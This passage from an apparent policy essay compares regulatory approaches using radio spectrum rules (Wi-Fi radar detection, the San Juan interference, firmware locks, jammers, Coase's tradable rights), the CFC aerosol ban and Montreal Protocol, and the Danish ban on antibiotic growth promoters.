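The limits on radio transmission lapsed for seven months, and the harm appeared at once. Radio therefore allows a comparison of conditions with and without the rule, which the supersonic ban does not. This is good evidence that some rule was necessary, but it does not show whether the rule had to be a government licence.

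### Transmitting without a licence

Some transmitters, such as those in baby monitors, are too weak to be worth licensing. The FCC has exempted very weak devices since 1938, under what is now Part 15 of its rules. According to the FCC's *First Report and Order* (2014), operators must not cause harmful interference and must accept any interference they receive. An operator who does cause harmful interference must correct it immediately or stop transmitting. Power limits make harmful interference unlikely. At 2.4 GHz, the frequency of the first popular Wi-Fi equipment, the usual limit is one watt from the transmitter.

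Most owners of unlicensed devices have never heard of these conditions, so the FCC relies on manufacturers, which must have each design tested and certified before selling it. Part 15's limits on how owners use their devices therefore depend on limits on what the devices can do, which manufacturers must meet.

In 1985 the FCC let unlicensed devices of up to one watt use three bands where industrial heaters and microwave ovens already produced radio noise. It required them to spread their signals over a wide range of frequencies, so that little power fell on any one frequency. Engineers agreed on the first Wi-Fi standard in 1997 and a faster one in 1999. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry's trade body, estimated that about 21 billion Wi-Fi devices were in use in 2024.

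Nobody can say how much of this would have happened under licensing. Cheap chips and the spread of home internet connections would have created demand for wireless links anyway. But a company that sold routers in 1999 did not have to buy spectrum or wait for approval, and its customers did not have to apply for anything. The same freedom helped the makers of cordless phones and Bluetooth headsets, and no holder of the band had to predict which product would succeed.

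### Routers and weather radar

Wi-Fi soon needed more spectrum. The FCC opened frequencies around 5 GHz to unlicensed devices in 1997 and added more in 2003, predicting that the second decision would help bring broadband to people who had none (Federal Register, 2004). The 2003 addition included 5.60 to 5.65 GHz, where the FAA's Terminal Doppler Weather Radars operate. These radars warn airports of microbursts, violent downdraughts that can force a landing aircraft into the ground. In August 1985 a microburst brought down Delta Flight 191 at Dallas–Fort Worth, killing 137 people.

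An ordinary power limit would not have protected the radars, because they rely on detecting very faint echoes. A device transmitting a few thousandths of a watt can interfere with one from tens of kilometres away, according to a government history of the episode, *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment of 5 GHz … Devices* (Sanders, Drocella and colleagues, 2019). The FCC therefore required routers in the shared bands to detect radar and avoid its frequencies, a technique known as *dynamic frequency selection*.

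The router must first listen on a channel for 60 seconds. If it detects no radar, it may start transmitting, but it must keep listening in the gaps between its own bursts of data. Once it detects a radar, it has 10 seconds to leave the channel. In that time it may send ordinary traffic for at most 200 milliseconds, plus brief control signals that direct phones and laptops to the next channel. The router may not use the old channel for at least 30 minutes, and must listen there for another 60 seconds before it returns.

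The difficult part was deciding how faint a radar signal should trigger this response. The engineers used the fact that radio weakens equally in both directions along the same path. If a radar transmits at 250,000 watts and a router at one watt, the router receives the radar 250,000 times as strongly as the radar receives the router, whatever lies between them. The strength of the radar signal at the router therefore indicates how much the router would interfere with the radar. Government engineers had found that radars begin to lose targets when interference reaches about a quarter of the receiver's own background noise. From that level, they calculated a trigger of about 0.4 billionths of a watt for more powerful routers.

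As a compromise, only the router checks for radar, because putting detection in every phone and laptop would have cost too much. A laptop by a window could therefore in principle interfere with a radar that the router in the basement cannot detect. Manufacturers also had to detect radars they knew little about. Some military signals are secret, and the government did not want software that recognised only a few known models, so its test pulses covered a range of plausible radars. No manufacturer owned equipment for such tests, so the government built a test system at its laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, for roughly $650,000 and let companies use it for free. The first routers with radar detection reached consumers in July 2006, ten years after the FCC first proposed opening the band.

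### Interference in San Juan

In early 2009 the FAA reported interference to its weather radars. The problem was worst in San Juan, Puerto Rico, followed by the New York City area. TV Technology's *FCC Cites Utah Broadband for FAA Radar Interference* later described a New York television station whose own weather radar had become almost unusable.

The FAA sent a team to San Juan with the FCC and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's use of radio. The team finished its work at the radar by the second day and spent the rest of the two weeks finding the transmitters. Puerto Rico is mountainous, and small internet providers had installed 5 GHz links on high ground to reach their customers, often in direct sight of the radar.

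Sanders and colleagues, some of whom took part, describe several causes. One illegally imported device had no radar detection. Some operators had replaced the supplied antennas with more powerful ones. Others had changed the country setting. Manufacturers sold one model worldwide and let the installer choose the country from a menu, and most countries did not require radar detection. An American operator who picked "Brazil" got a router that never paused for a radar, and word of the trick spread quickly.

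Some of the San Juan devices, though, were legal, unaltered and properly installed, and still failed to detect the radar. Tests on an FAA radar in Oklahoma City showed that a router could pass certification but fail to detect an actual radar, because the test pulses were not similar enough to those the weather radars transmitted. The regulators had to add new pulses to the test.

The FCC gave a different account in a 2014 order, stating that no case had been traced to certified equipment operating properly and that most of the offending devices were approved only for a neighbouring band. The FCC and the engineers agree that illegal changes caused much of the trouble. The engineers' account is more convincing on whether the test was also at fault, because they reproduced the failure on a working radar and the FCC itself added a new test pulse in the same order.

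Rocket launch sites had a similar problem. Radar crews at Cape Canaveral tried aiming their beams at the interfering routers to make them change frequency, but none did. Sanders and colleagues attribute this to the launch radars' pulse rate, which fell outside the range in the certification test. The crews estimated that about 90% of their interference came from a neighbouring band where the FCC has never required radar detection. If interference makes a safety officer lose track of a rocket, the officer may have to destroy it even if it is flying perfectly.

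### Fines, and what they achieved

The FCC stopped certifying new devices with radar detection for nearly three years while it investigated. It also pursued individual operators. Sanders and colleagues list 53 enforcement actions from January 2007 to August 2019, 22 of them involving companies in Puerto Rico. One San Juan company, Ayustar, appears four times between 2010 and 2013. The fines were modest. Fraser, on the website of the testing company Rhein Tech, reports three proposed penalties of $25,000 each against Puerto Rican providers that had switched off radar detection.

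The list contains 25 enforcement actions for 2010 to 2012, 13 for 2013 to 2015 and 9 for 2016 to 2018. The decline could reflect less interference or less enforcement. The FCC voted in 2015 to close 11 of its 24 field offices, and nobody has published comparable counts of the interference itself.

Finding an offender took skilled people with direction-finding equipment, and it did not stop the next operator from using the same menu. Sanders and colleagues concluded that some installers will disable a protective feature if they can, even when they expect a fine. They recommended that manufacturers make such changes as hard as physically possible.

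### From a condition of use to a software lock

The FCC had already begun to do this after the first investigations, when it told manufacturers to remove the country menu from devices sold in the United States. The 2014 order went much further, because the agency had learned that most 5 GHz devices could run on a wide range of frequencies set by software, so a software change could turn any of them into an illegal transmitter. The order required manufacturers to prevent unauthorised software changes in all unlicensed 5 GHz devices, including those approved only for bands without radar, and to explain their method when applying for certification.

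The FCC chose this measure over others that would have left owners freer. It decided that making each device broadcast an identifying signal, which would have helped inspectors trace offenders, was not worth the cost. It also rejected a database of radar locations that routers would consult, saying that existing equipment would need a major refit. An industry group already ran a voluntary database for internet providers. In exchange for tighter control over its devices, the same order let the industry use higher power and transmit outdoors in another part of the band.

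In 2026 the FAA proposed replacing a speed limit with a limit on the noise itself. The FCC had moved in the opposite direction, from forbidding interference to forbidding devices that their owners could reprogram to interfere.

The side effects soon appeared. Many router owners replace the manufacturer's *firmware*, the software built into a device, with free alternatives such as DD-WRT, some for extra features and others because manufacturers stop fixing security flaws in older models. FCC guidance to manufacturers referred to devices "flashed" with third-party firmware and named DD-WRT in a footnote. In 2015 the agency proposed similar security rules for many more kinds of radio equipment. More than 1,000 people objected through a website run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The Software Freedom Law Center (2015) argued that the FCC had no legal authority over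 software that does not affect a radio's transmissions.

The agency's chief engineer replied, in the FCC's *Securing RF Devices Amid Changing Technology*, that the rules did not require manufacturers to block third-party firmware. That was true, but blocking all of it was an easy way for a manufacturer to satisfy the FCC and get certified. The FCC had found that some models from TP-Link, a large router maker, had a setting that let users exceed the approved power on certain channels. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) explains that the company's fix also blocked all third-party firmware.

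In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 and to work with outside developers so that customers could install their own firmware. The communications lawyers who write CommLawBlog pointed out that no FCC rule required routers to accept such software, and they could not recall another settlement term based on a policy that was not in any rule. EFF (2016) welcomed the outcome but noted that manufacturers still had reason to lock the low-level firmware that controls the radio. TP-Link said outside developers would have to show that their software gave no access to the router's frequency and power settings.

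The dispute shows that a capability rule can burden many people who are unlikely to cause harm. Few of the people who installed DD-WRT lived near a weather radar, and many of them made their routers more secure by installing it. Locking only the radio settings would have protected the radars with little effect on these users, but separating the radio from the rest of the software takes engineering work, and the 2014 order gave manufacturers no reason to do it.

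The certification system can also serve purposes other than preventing interference. In March 2026 the FCC added all foreign-made consumer routers to its list of equipment it considers a threat to national security, so new models can no longer get the certificate they need for sale. Existing approvals remain valid, but changes to approved routers are generally prohibited, with a waiver for critical updates (*FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List*, 2026). The waiver was due to run until 1 March 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026), and Modern Signal lists an extension dated 8 May. The FCC did not need a new inspection body for this because every router already had to go through its approval process.

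### Why the law bans the sale of jammers

A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out other signals, usually those of mobile phones, satellite navigation or Wi-Fi. The Communications Act restricts use by prohibiting deliberate interference with licensed or authorised communications. It also prohibits making, importing, selling or shipping radio devices that do not meet the FCC's requirements, and the FCC will not certify a device whose purpose is to interfere. A private buyer therefore cannot lawfully get a jammer. The main exceptions are for the federal government and for exports.

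The FCC's ban on private jammers prevents very little legitimate use, because they do nothing except interfere, whereas a router that can cause interference also carries a family's internet traffic. The trade-off that Anderljung and Hazell describe, in which limits on a capability prevent more legitimate use than misuse, therefore hardly arises.

Jammers are also small, cheap and mobile, so their users are hard to find. In 2012 FCC agents traced interference with a satellite-based landing aid at Newark airport to a pickup truck. The driver had bought a jammer to stop his employer from tracking him, and the FCC proposed a fine of almost $32,000 the following year. Other drivers could have used jammers on the same motorway without being traced, and a jammer may block an emergency call before an inspector arrives.

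A ban on sales is also hard to enforce when the seller is abroad. In 2016 the FCC fined C.T.S. Technology, a Chinese retailer, $34.9 million for selling jammers to Americans, but it is unlikely to collect such a sum from a company in Shenzhen. The ban works best against shops and large online marketplaces that have assets or business in the United States.

The FCC does not ban every device that can block a signal. Marriott paid $600,000 in 2014 after staff at a Nashville hotel used a Wi-Fi security system to disconnect guests from their own hotspots. Network managers use such systems to remove impostor networks, so the agency punished the conduct and left the product on sale. In September 2025 the FCC proposed an exception to the jammer ban that would let state and local prisons jam phones that prisoners hold illegally.

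### Coase's case for tradable rights

The economist Ronald Coase challenged the licensing system in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). Supporters of licensing argued that frequencies were scarce and that 1926 had shown what happened without government control. Coase replied that nearly everything people want is scarce, and that prices usually decide who gets it. He blamed the trouble of 1926 on a lack of property rights. Farming would also be chaotic if anyone could plant crops in any field, but that would not be a reason to have a commission choose the farmers.

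Coase also argued that stations could settle how much interference to allow by trading rights. Suppose that station A would earn an extra $50,000 a year by raising its power, and that the interference would cost station B $30,000. If A has the right to transmit at the higher power, it will do so. If B has the right to clear reception, A can pay it $40,000 to accept the interference, which leaves each station $10,000 better off. A raises its power in both cases. If the damage to B were $80,000, A would not raise its power in either case, because B would pay A not to if A held the right, and A could not profitably buy B's consent if B held it. Once the law assigns the right, the two stations can agree on the power level themselves, provided that bargaining costs little.

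Some history supports Coase. In November 1926 a court in Illinois protected the station WGN from a newcomer on a nearby frequency, reasoning that WGN had acquired a right to its frequency by using it first. The economist Thomas Hazlett has argued that judges were building a system of property rights and that Congress acted partly to stop them. One local decision is weak evidence that the courts could have settled interference disputes among several hundred stations, some of them a thousand miles apart, but it shows that licensing was not the only possible remedy.

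Later critics added that licensing is slow and favours companies already on the air. In 1945 the FCC moved FM radio to a new band, which made several hundred thousand receivers useless and set back a rival to the established AM stations. Engineers at Bell Labs described a cellular telephone system in 1947, but the first commercial service in the United States did not open until 1983, four years after one in Tokyo. The economists Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley estimated in 1991 that the FCC's delay had cost the country about $86 billion. Some of the wait was technical, because early cellular networks needed computers and electronics that did not exist in the 1950s.

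Congress accepted part of Coase's argument in 1993, when it authorised the FCC to auction licences. The auctions have raised more than $200 billion, and holders can now sell or lease many licences. Congress let the FCC's auction authority lapse in March 2023 and renewed it in July 2025. The FCC still limits holders to the power levels and boundaries it writes into each licence.

Defenders of regulation reply that bargaining is easy between two stations but impossible among millions of routers. The owner of a router in San Juan doesn't know that it is disturbing a radar, and the passengers who depend on the radar can't offer to pay the owner to stop. Supporters of unlicensed spectrum, such as the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, add that Wi-Fi grew in bands that nobody owned, so nobody could charge for entry. Hazlett replies that free access has a hidden opportunity cost, because nobody learns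 what a licensed user would have paid for the same frequencies.

The dispute between Ligado and users of the Global Positioning System (GPS) supports arguments both for and against settling interference through clear rights and bargaining. Ligado, formerly LightSquared, held satellite frequencies next to those of GPS and wanted to use them for a mobile network on the ground. Many GPS receivers pick up signals from outside their own band, so the network would have disturbed them even if it stayed within its own frequencies. Coase would have said that the transmitter and the receivers caused the harm jointly, and that whichever could change more cheaply should do so. The FCC blocked the plan in 2012 and approved it in 2020 over the objections of the Defense Department, and the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2025 without having built the network. Clear rights might have produced a settlement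 years earlier, but the receivers were already in aircraft and weapons, and no single seller could have agreed a price on behalf of everyone who relied on them.

### Sharing by location, 2025 and 2026

The FCC rejected a location database for weather radar in 2014, but such databases have since become one of its main tools elsewhere. A router can detect a radar from its transmissions, but it can't detect the receiving end of a microwave link, which may belong to a power company or an ambulance service, because the receiver doesn't transmit. The FCC knows where each receiver is, so a device that can determine its own position can look up which frequencies to avoid.

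The FCC opened the 6 GHz band to Wi-Fi in 2020. Powerful outdoor routers in the band must report their position to an automated system, which sends back the channels and power levels they may use. The FCC approved the first operators of these systems in 2024. In April 2025 it adopted a related approach for the 37 to 37.6 GHz band, which companies share with the military. A company gets a non-exclusive national licence and must clear each new site through a coordinator, which keeps a register and checks for conflicts.

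On 29 January 2026 all three commissioners approved rules for a class of portable, unlicensed 6 GHz devices, according to a news release from the FCC (2026). Each access point must be able to determine its own location and avoid prohibited frequencies inside exclusion zones (Federal Register, 2026). The rules took effect on 27 April. They allow up to 24 decibel-milliwatts, or about a quarter of a watt, according to a summary from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). That is about ten times the limit for portable 6 GHz devices that need no location check. Phones and other devices connected to the access point must transmit at a quarter of its authorised power.

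The FCC also asked for comments on letting low-power indoor equipment operate on cruise ships. Ships were among the sources of interference at Cape Canaveral. Many ships there sail under foreign flags and may carry routers set for another country.

Location rules waste less spectrum than a uniform power limit, because a router far from any microwave receiver can use frequencies that a router beside one cannot. They are also easier to revise, since adding a receiver or enlarging an exclusion zone only requires changing the data. But they still work only if the owner cannot give the device a false position, so the FCC has to protect the location software as it protects the radar detection.

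## CFC spray cans: a ban on one use, then limits on production

A sonic boom affects only people near the flight path, and a transmitter interferes only with receivers within range, so limits on location could protect them. The harm from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used as propellants in spray cans, isn't confined to the area where they are released. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most sprays but still allowed them in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. By 1985 Americans were using more CFCs than before 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit production.

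### Why only the total matters

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, are not very toxic and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, blow bubbles into plastic foam, clean circuit boards and push liquids out of spray cans. The two most common were CFC-11 and CFC-12.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability was a danger. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. The CFCs destroy it in three steps:

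1. Ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen.
3. A stray oxygen atom pulls that oxygen away from the chlorine, which is then free to attack another ozone molecule.

One chlorine atom can repeat the cycle many thousands of times. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

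Winds mix CFCs through the whole atmosphere long before they break down, so a kilogram from a can of hairspray in Ohio does the same damage as a kilogram from a scrapped refrigerator in Osaka. CFC-11 lasts roughly 50 years and CFC-12 roughly 100, so the harm depends on total emissions over a long period.

Products differ in how soon they release their CFCs. A paper by the CFC manufacturers' Fluorocarbon Program Panel, circulated by the United Nations Environment Programme (1982), assumed a delay of six months for sprays and two months for flexible foam. A refrigerator or a slab of insulation can hold its CFCs for decades, so moving a tonne from hairspray to insulation only delays the harm.

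### The 1978 ban

Sprays were the obvious target because they accounted for about 62% of American CFC-11 and CFC-12 use in 1974, compared with 24% for refrigerants and 9% for plastics, according to Bohm's *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons*. They were also the easiest use to give up, since a roll-on deodorant or a pump bottle does much the same job.

Three agencies acted together in March 1978 because each had authority over different products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covered deodorants, hairsprays and perfumes, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covered pesticides and industrial sprays, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covered household cleaners and air fresheners. The CPSC expected the ban to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans that Americans bought each year. Most of the rest already used other propellants.

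EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) sets out the ban's three steps. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October 1978. Companies had to stop making the sprays on 15 December, and stop shipping them between states on 15 April 1979. Shops could still sell their remaining stock. The first step was the easiest to police, because only five companies made CFCs in bulk in the United States.

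The agencies exempted "essential" sprays, including asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, some insecticides, and sprays for cleaning electrical equipment and maintaining aircraft. The rule also covered CFCs only as propellants, so they stayed legal in sprays as solvents or active ingredients, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Party streamers and noise horns that ran on CFCs remained on sale until the EPA banned them in 1993.

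Most manufacturers switched to propane and butane, which cost less than CFCs but are flammable, so they had to convert their filling lines. Bohm judged the effects on consumers and jobs modest. In *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies*, Ambler (1986), a British government economist, noted concerns about flammability and possible cancer risks from another substitute, methylene chloride, but found little evidence of what these dangers cost.

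Much of the drop in CFC releases from spray cans came before the ban. According to the EPA's 1978 announcement, releases from aerosols fell 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Some companies were responding to customers who had read about the ozone layer, and others probably expected a ban, so the rule caused only part of the total reduction.

### How much of the saving was lost

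EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) reports that aerosols made up more than half of American CFC consumption in the mid-1970s. CFC use in aerosols then fell by about 95%, which cut the national total by nearly half. But CFC use in refrigeration, foams and solvents grew so much that by 1985 total consumption was above its pre-1974 level.

If CFC consumption before 1974 is set at 100 units, with 50 of them in aerosols, a 95% cut in aerosols leaves a total of 52.5. For the total to return to 100, other uses must have nearly doubled, from 50 units to 97.5. By this measure, growth in other uses had offset the entire annual reduction after about seven years.

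Displacement may explain only part of that growth. If refrigeration and foams would have grown just as fast without the ban, and aerosols had stayed at 50 units, Americans would have used about 147 units in 1985, so the ban cut that year's consumption by about a third. If the ban caused all the growth, it did not reduce consumption that year.

The American figures cover only a few dates, but two tables from the United Nations climate secretariat, UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), give yearly sales by the manufacturers around the world that reported them. Added together, in thousands of tonnes, they show:

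| Year | Aerosols | Refrigeration and air conditioning | Foams | Other | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | 432 | 155 | 112 | 52 | 751 |
| 1977 | 351 | 181 | 141 | 31 | 703 |
| 1978 | 307 | 187 | 146 | 41 | 681 |
| 1979 | 255 | 195 | 165 | 32 | 647 |
| 1980 | 243 | 191 | 173 | 32 | 640 |
| 1981 | 222 | 195 | 185 | 37 | 638 |
| 1982 | 208 | 180 | 177 | 34 | 599 |
| 1983 | 212 | 201 | 195 | 39 | 647 |
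| 1984 | 219 | 211 | 223 | 41 | 694 |
| 1985 | 220 | 212 | 231 | 40 | 703 |
| 1986 | 224 | 224 | 253 | 47 | 749 |
| 1987 | 225 | 247 | 291 | 44 | 807 |
| 1988 | 177 | 268 | 312 | 41 | 797 |
| 1989 | 98 | 272 | 265 | 48 | 682 |
| 1990 | 49 | 182 | 211 | 22 | 464 |

Between 1976 and 1986, CFC sales for aerosols fell by 208,000 tonnes while sales for all other uses rose by 206,000 tonnes, offsetting 99% of the fall. These figures leave out CFC-113, the main CFC solvent, whose use was growing quickly.

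Ambler explains how a ban on one use of CFCs could increase other uses. When demand falls, producers with idle factories cut their prices, which attracts new customers. Ambler expected the effect to be temporary because no producer will sell for long at a price that doesn't cover its full costs.

The figures for refrigeration fit that expectation, since its use of CFC-12 grew no faster after the ban than before it. Based on the cumulative totals in UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Production and release data*, refrigeration used about 108,000 tonnes in 1973 and 128,000 in 1976, a rise of nearly 6% a year. From 1976 to 1986, use rose 4.5% a year.

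Foams are a more doubtful case. The matching totals in UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Production and release data* imply that sales of CFC-11 for rigid, closed-cell foam fell from 62,000 tonnes in 1973 to 52,000 in 1976, then climbed to 130,000 by 1986. Cheap CFC-11 may have contributed, but the oil shocks of the 1970s had also made builders want more insulation, and much of this foam was used for that. Foams of every kind grew by 141,000 tonnes, about two-thirds of the fall in aerosols, but the aerosol bans probably caused far less growth than that. Most of the saving disappeared because the other uses were growing anyway and nobody had limited them.

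### Why the Montreal Protocol limited production

The EPA knew that aerosols were only part of the problem. In 1978 it expected to decide the following year whether to control CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, and according to the Cato Institute, it was seriously considering wider limits by mid-1980. In *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, a RAND Corporation study, Palmer and Quinn (1981) estimated that capping American production would cost the economy between $275 million and $342 million. A cap would also transfer up to 12 times that amount from the industries that used CFCs, and their customers, to other parts of the economy. Those industries had a strong reason to oppose a cap, and the EPA did not adopt one until 1988.

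The evidence changed in 1985, when scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Later work traced this "hole" to CFCs.

In a paper for a 1986 workshop that prepared the negotiations, Ambler argued for limiting the total instead of particular uses, partly because of cost. Suppose that sprays use 100 tonnes of a CFC a year and foams use 200, at a price of $1 a kilogram. Suppose also that in each industry the buyer who values the gas most would pay $3 a kilogram, and that the value of further kilograms falls evenly to $1. Banning the gas in sprays saves 100 tonnes and costs spray buyers $100,000, because they valued each kilogram at an average of $1 more than they paid. A cap of 200 tonnes on the total saves the same amount by raising the price to about $1.67. Both industries then give up the third of their use that they value least, and the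 loss from that forgone use is about $33,000.

This argument had less force against the American ban than it seems to, since sprays had good, cheap substitutes and would have been among the first uses to disappear under a cap too. There were two stronger arguments for a cap. It limits the total whatever happens to demand, and a government can enforce it by monitoring a few chemical companies instead of thousands of foam makers and repair shops. Ambler's preference also suited European governments. The European Community had frozen its production capacity in 1980 at a level well above actual output. It had also asked for less CFC in sprays, and by 1985 that use had fallen 35% from its 1976 level, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985).

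In September 1987, twenty-three countries, including the United States, signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. It froze the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and required a cut to half of those levels by 1998. The limits covered both production and consumption, which the treaty defined as production plus imports minus exports. Under a limit on production alone, a country could have imported as much as it liked, and under a limit on consumption alone, its factories could have supplied countries outside the treaty.

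Each government could choose how to meet its limit. Countries that still used CFCs in spray cans could start with that easy cut, which the United States had already made. The EPA gave American producers and importers tradable allowances in proportion to their 1986 business, and Congress added a tax on CFCs in 1990. These measures raised the price of CFCs, which gave every user a reason to look for alternatives.

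The Protocol also required regular reviews of the science, a requirement that the American ban on supersonic flight over land lacked. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for CFCs to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Sales by the reporting manufacturers fell from 807,000 tonnes in 1987 to about 34,000 in 2000.

### The uses that stayed exempt

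The Protocol kept a few exemptions for particular uses. After 1996 a country could ask the other parties for an annual CFC allowance for essential uses, which for the United States were mostly asthma inhalers, according to FDA's *Administrative practice and procedure*. FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005) ended the essential status of albuterol, the most common inhaler drug, once other propellants could replace CFCs. The change took effect at the end of 2008 and raised costs for many patients, because the CFC-free inhalers were under patent and had no generic versions.

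A larger exemption covers feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, such as plastics. The parties exempted them because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. The production limits have been highly successful, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from this exempted use are slowing the ozone layer's repair. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstocks and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade.

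### What happened to the ozone layer

Concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

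Single years are a poor guide to the recovery because the weather changes the size of the hole. At its worst in 2025, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was worse because of the weather, but NOAA (2026) still considers the recovery on track.

The limits have had one serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected, and measurements later pointed to factories in north-eastern China. Those emissions have dropped sharply since 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023). Because the harm depends on the total in the atmosphere, air samples from a few stations were enough to reveal illegal production that no inspector had found.

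### Did the aerosol ban fail or buy time?

Critics of the ban can point out that American CFC consumption was higher in 1985 than before anyone had acted to limit it. The ban may also have made further action less urgent, since the familiar sprays were gone and the EPA put off its decision on refrigerators. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped looking for new refrigerants around 1980, when stricter rules seemed less likely, and started again in 1986.

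The defence of the ban is that avoiding a tonne of CFC emissions in 1980 still makes a difference in 2026. If aerosol sales had stayed at their 1976 level, the reporting manufacturers would have sold about 1.9 million tonnes more for sprays between 1977 and 1986, or about two and a half years of sales for all uses. Shoppers, Canada, Sweden and the European Community were responsible for some of this reduction, and some of the CFCs no longer used in sprays probably went into foams instead. Even so, the reduction was large for a measure that cost consumers so little.

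The spray-can ban only partly proved that substitutes for CFCs worked. Propane in hairspray showed that one industry could do without CFCs, but refrigerators needed different chemicals, and companies developed most of those as production limits approached. In 1988, the head of DuPont's CFC division spoke of the chance of a "billion-pound market" in alternatives, according to Dialogue Earth. The World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* found that many American industries then gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than they had expected.

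The ban achieved its purpose at low cost, and displacement to other uses offset only part of the gain. Its weakness was that it left about half of American consumption free to grow and did not bind other countries. It was a worthwhile first step, but the next step came nine years later.

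## Antibiotics in livestock: banning a purpose

The American spray-can ban left other uses of CFCs free to grow, but the banned use was easy to tell apart from the others. With farm antibiotics, the banned use and the legal one can involve the same drug in the same pig, and no blood test can show which purpose the farmer had in mind. A European farmer may give tylosin, a common antibiotic, to a pig with diarrhoea if a vet prescribes it, but since 1999 has not been allowed to give it to a healthy pig to make it grow faster.

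### How low doses breed resistance

Antibiotic *growth promoters* are low doses of antibiotics that farmers mix into the feed of healthy animals. Nearly all Danish pigs once ate them continuously until a few weeks before slaughter, according to *The effect of discontinued use of antimicrobial growth promoters* (Vigre, Larsen and colleagues, 2007). A tonne of feed for young pigs might contain 10 to 40 grams of the antibiotic tylosin. Animals on such feed typically grow a few per cent faster. Scientists are unsure why, but the drug probably suppresses gut bacteria that would otherwise consume nutrients or cause mild infections.

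It also changes which bacteria survive. A few of the bacteria in a pig's gut may carry a gene that protects them from the drug. The drug kills or slows the rest, so the resistant ones multiply. Many resistance genes sit on pieces of DNA that one bacterium can pass to another, sometimes of a different species. Resistant bacteria reach people through meat, manure or contact with animals, and a person who carries them may later develop an infection that the usual drug can't cure.

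East German pig farmers began using the antibiotic nourseothricin as a growth promoter in 1981. Doctors did not use it or any related drug, since these drugs damage the kidneys, so resistance in people was unlikely to have come from medicine. By 1983 researchers had found resistance in 33% of the *E. coli* (a common gut bacterium) they took from piglets, 18% from farm workers, 17% from the workers' families and 16% from local outpatients with no apparent contact with pigs. They found none where farmers did not use the drug. Webb, Angulo and colleagues (2017), in *Illustrative examples of probable transfer of resistance determinants from food animals*, point out that few researchers had looked for this resistance before 1981.

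Resistance can also decline after a farm stops using an antibiotic. *Unveiling the Impact of Antibiotics and Alternative Methods for Animal Husbandry* summarises a 1976 American study of a chicken-farming family. Within six months of the farm adding tetracycline to its feed, tetracycline-resistant bacteria became five times as common in the family as in their neighbours. Six months after the farm stopped using the drug, the family's level was back to that of the neighbours.

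Antibiotic resistance is an externality, so a farmer has little reason to act alone to reduce it. A farmer who gives up growth promoters loses the weight they add to animals, while resistant bacteria from other farms still reach the same shops and hospitals.

### Denmark gives up growth promoters

Denmark acted first against avoparcin, a close chemical relative of vancomycin, which hospitals in the 1990s reserved for infections that resisted almost every other antibiotic. Danish farmers used 24,000 kg of avoparcin in 1994, while Danish doctors, according to Webb and colleagues, used at most 408 kg of vancomycin. The Danish government banned avoparcin in May 1995, after researchers found that farm animals carried vancomycin-resistant enterococci, gut bacteria that can infect hospital patients.

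Denmark banned a second growth promoter, virginiamycin, in January 1998. Pig and poultry producers then voluntarily stopped using the rest, first in chickens and older pigs and, by the end of 1999, in piglets. Growth promoters had made up more than half of the antibiotics given to Danish animals in 1994, according to Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues (2007), in *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program*.

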